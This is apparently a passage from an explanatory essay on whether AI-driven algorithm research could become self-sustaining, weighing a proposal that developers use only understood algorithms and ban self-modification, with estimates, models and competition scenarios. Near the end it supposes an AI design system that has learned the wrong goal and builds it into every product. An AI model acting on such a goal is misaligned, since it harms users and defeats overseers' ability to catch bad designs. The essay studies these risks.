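*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power. With *T* = 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises *C* from 10 to 100, but raising *A* further adds nothing. If this is even roughly right, a small group whose AI keeps discovering better algorithms will get stuck without more computers. That would favour the defender's large organisation.

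A KANSI developer can still adopt any new algorithm that its researchers understand. It forgoes the additional progress that comes from letting AI systems invent algorithms that its researchers don't understand. The historical figures can't measure this additional progress because people did most of the inventing.

### How much AI research AI now does

Developers' own figures suggest that this additional progress is becoming important. According to Anthropic, its engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite both figures and take the second as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better research,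 and the share of computing could still be small if it started near zero.

Other measures also suggest an increase but are hard to interpret. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, while technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a 2025 experiment, AI tools made programmers less productive. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

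Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's contribution would cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which algorithmic progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay constant. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort, which they put at about 1.
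2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index, which nobody has measured well.
3. The number of points gained per unit of the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5.

The unknown number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

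Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still close to zero. If productivity has quadrupled since then, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required a ninefold increase.

At 9%, the feedback dies out. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then about 0.35%, for an eventual total of roughly 2.4%. At 15%, each round would be as large as the one before. Even at 9%, a developer that refuses to use this feedback gives up more than half of the total gain, because that share comes from the later rounds, in which AI improves AI.

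These numbers are rough. The 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the current figure could be higher. But the fourfold estimate behind it is probably inflated. A shortage of good data, human judgement or computing power for experiments could weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate one such bottleneck with a two-stage process whose overall efficiency *A* is given by 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. If both stages start at 10, *A* is 5. If AI improves the second stage to 1,000 but can't help with the first, *A* rises only to 9.9.

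They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in speeding up a program. Progress might therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics but not elsewhere. Alignment work would be among the slower areas if the critic in the comments on the KANSI article is right about how hard it is to check. Both sides of that debate could then be partly right, because AI would help with both alignment and capability work, but much more with capability.

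### Self-improving agents and improving development

The feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe runs through a whole company, including its researchers, computers and earlier models, so no single agent has to rewrite itself. K. Eric Drexler emphasised this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model of *comprehensive AI services*, AI agents are one kind of product that provides services, and progress doesn't have to come from them.

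Suppose a company sells greenhouse controllers and uses AI in its laboratory to design them. Each spring it tests a new version and sends it to growers, and the controllers run without changes until the next spring. The controllers improve from year to year, but none of them modifies itself. Drexler argues that strongly self-modifying agents lose their usefulness even as they become easier to build. Here, the company can test a new planner on a thousand simulated crops before releasing it, so it gains little from letting a controller rewrite its own planner during a harvest.

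*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models the development system as a whole. The strength of the feedback depends on how much AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain survives the rest of the development process, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The model includes the delay before an improvement increases research ability. Having people examine each new version would probably lengthen this delay, but it would give them a chance to stop a bad design.

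Drexler's distinction suggests that developers sacrifice little by accepting one part of the KANSI package, the ban on self-modification, because they can keep their finished agents from modifying themselves and still benefit from AI-driven progress. But if AI designed the new controller, the grower may receive a program that never changes and that no person understands. The requirement that people understand the algorithms is more restrictive, because it also applies in the laboratory, where it rules out any AI-made design that nobody can explain.

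The dangers Yudkowsky describes would also move to the laboratory. A design system that has learned the wrong goal could build that goal into every controller the company sells. The critic would answer that this is the ordinary alignment problem, which the company needs to solve whether or not anyone calls the process self-improvement.

### Competing without an agreement

Whether a developer can stay ahead while using only algorithms it understands depends on how large its lead is and how quickly its rivals gain on it. Suppose the developer has ten times as much computing power as a rival and its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency every year, while the rival uses whatever algorithms its AI invents.

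| Rival's yearly gain in efficiency | How long the tenfold lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 15 years |
| 6-fold | 3.3 years |
| 30-fold | 1 year |

The real times could be longer if the rival's algorithms need more computing power than the rival has. They could also be shorter, because better models bring in more money, which pays for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a separate feedback loop, which would also reduce the developer's lead.

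A well-resourced developer could therefore compete without an agreement if AI-made algorithms offer only a modest advantage, or if it needs to stay ahead for only a short time. The evidence up to 2025 is fairly compatible with a modest advantage, but the 2026 figures make that a riskier assumption, especially for a developer whose rivals have similar resources.

If coordination becomes necessary, the wording of the agreement will matter. Drexler's greenhouse company could accept a ban on self-rewriting agents without slowing its laboratory. A rule that people must understand every algorithm before anyone uses it would slow the laboratory considerably and give each company a reason to overstate its understanding.
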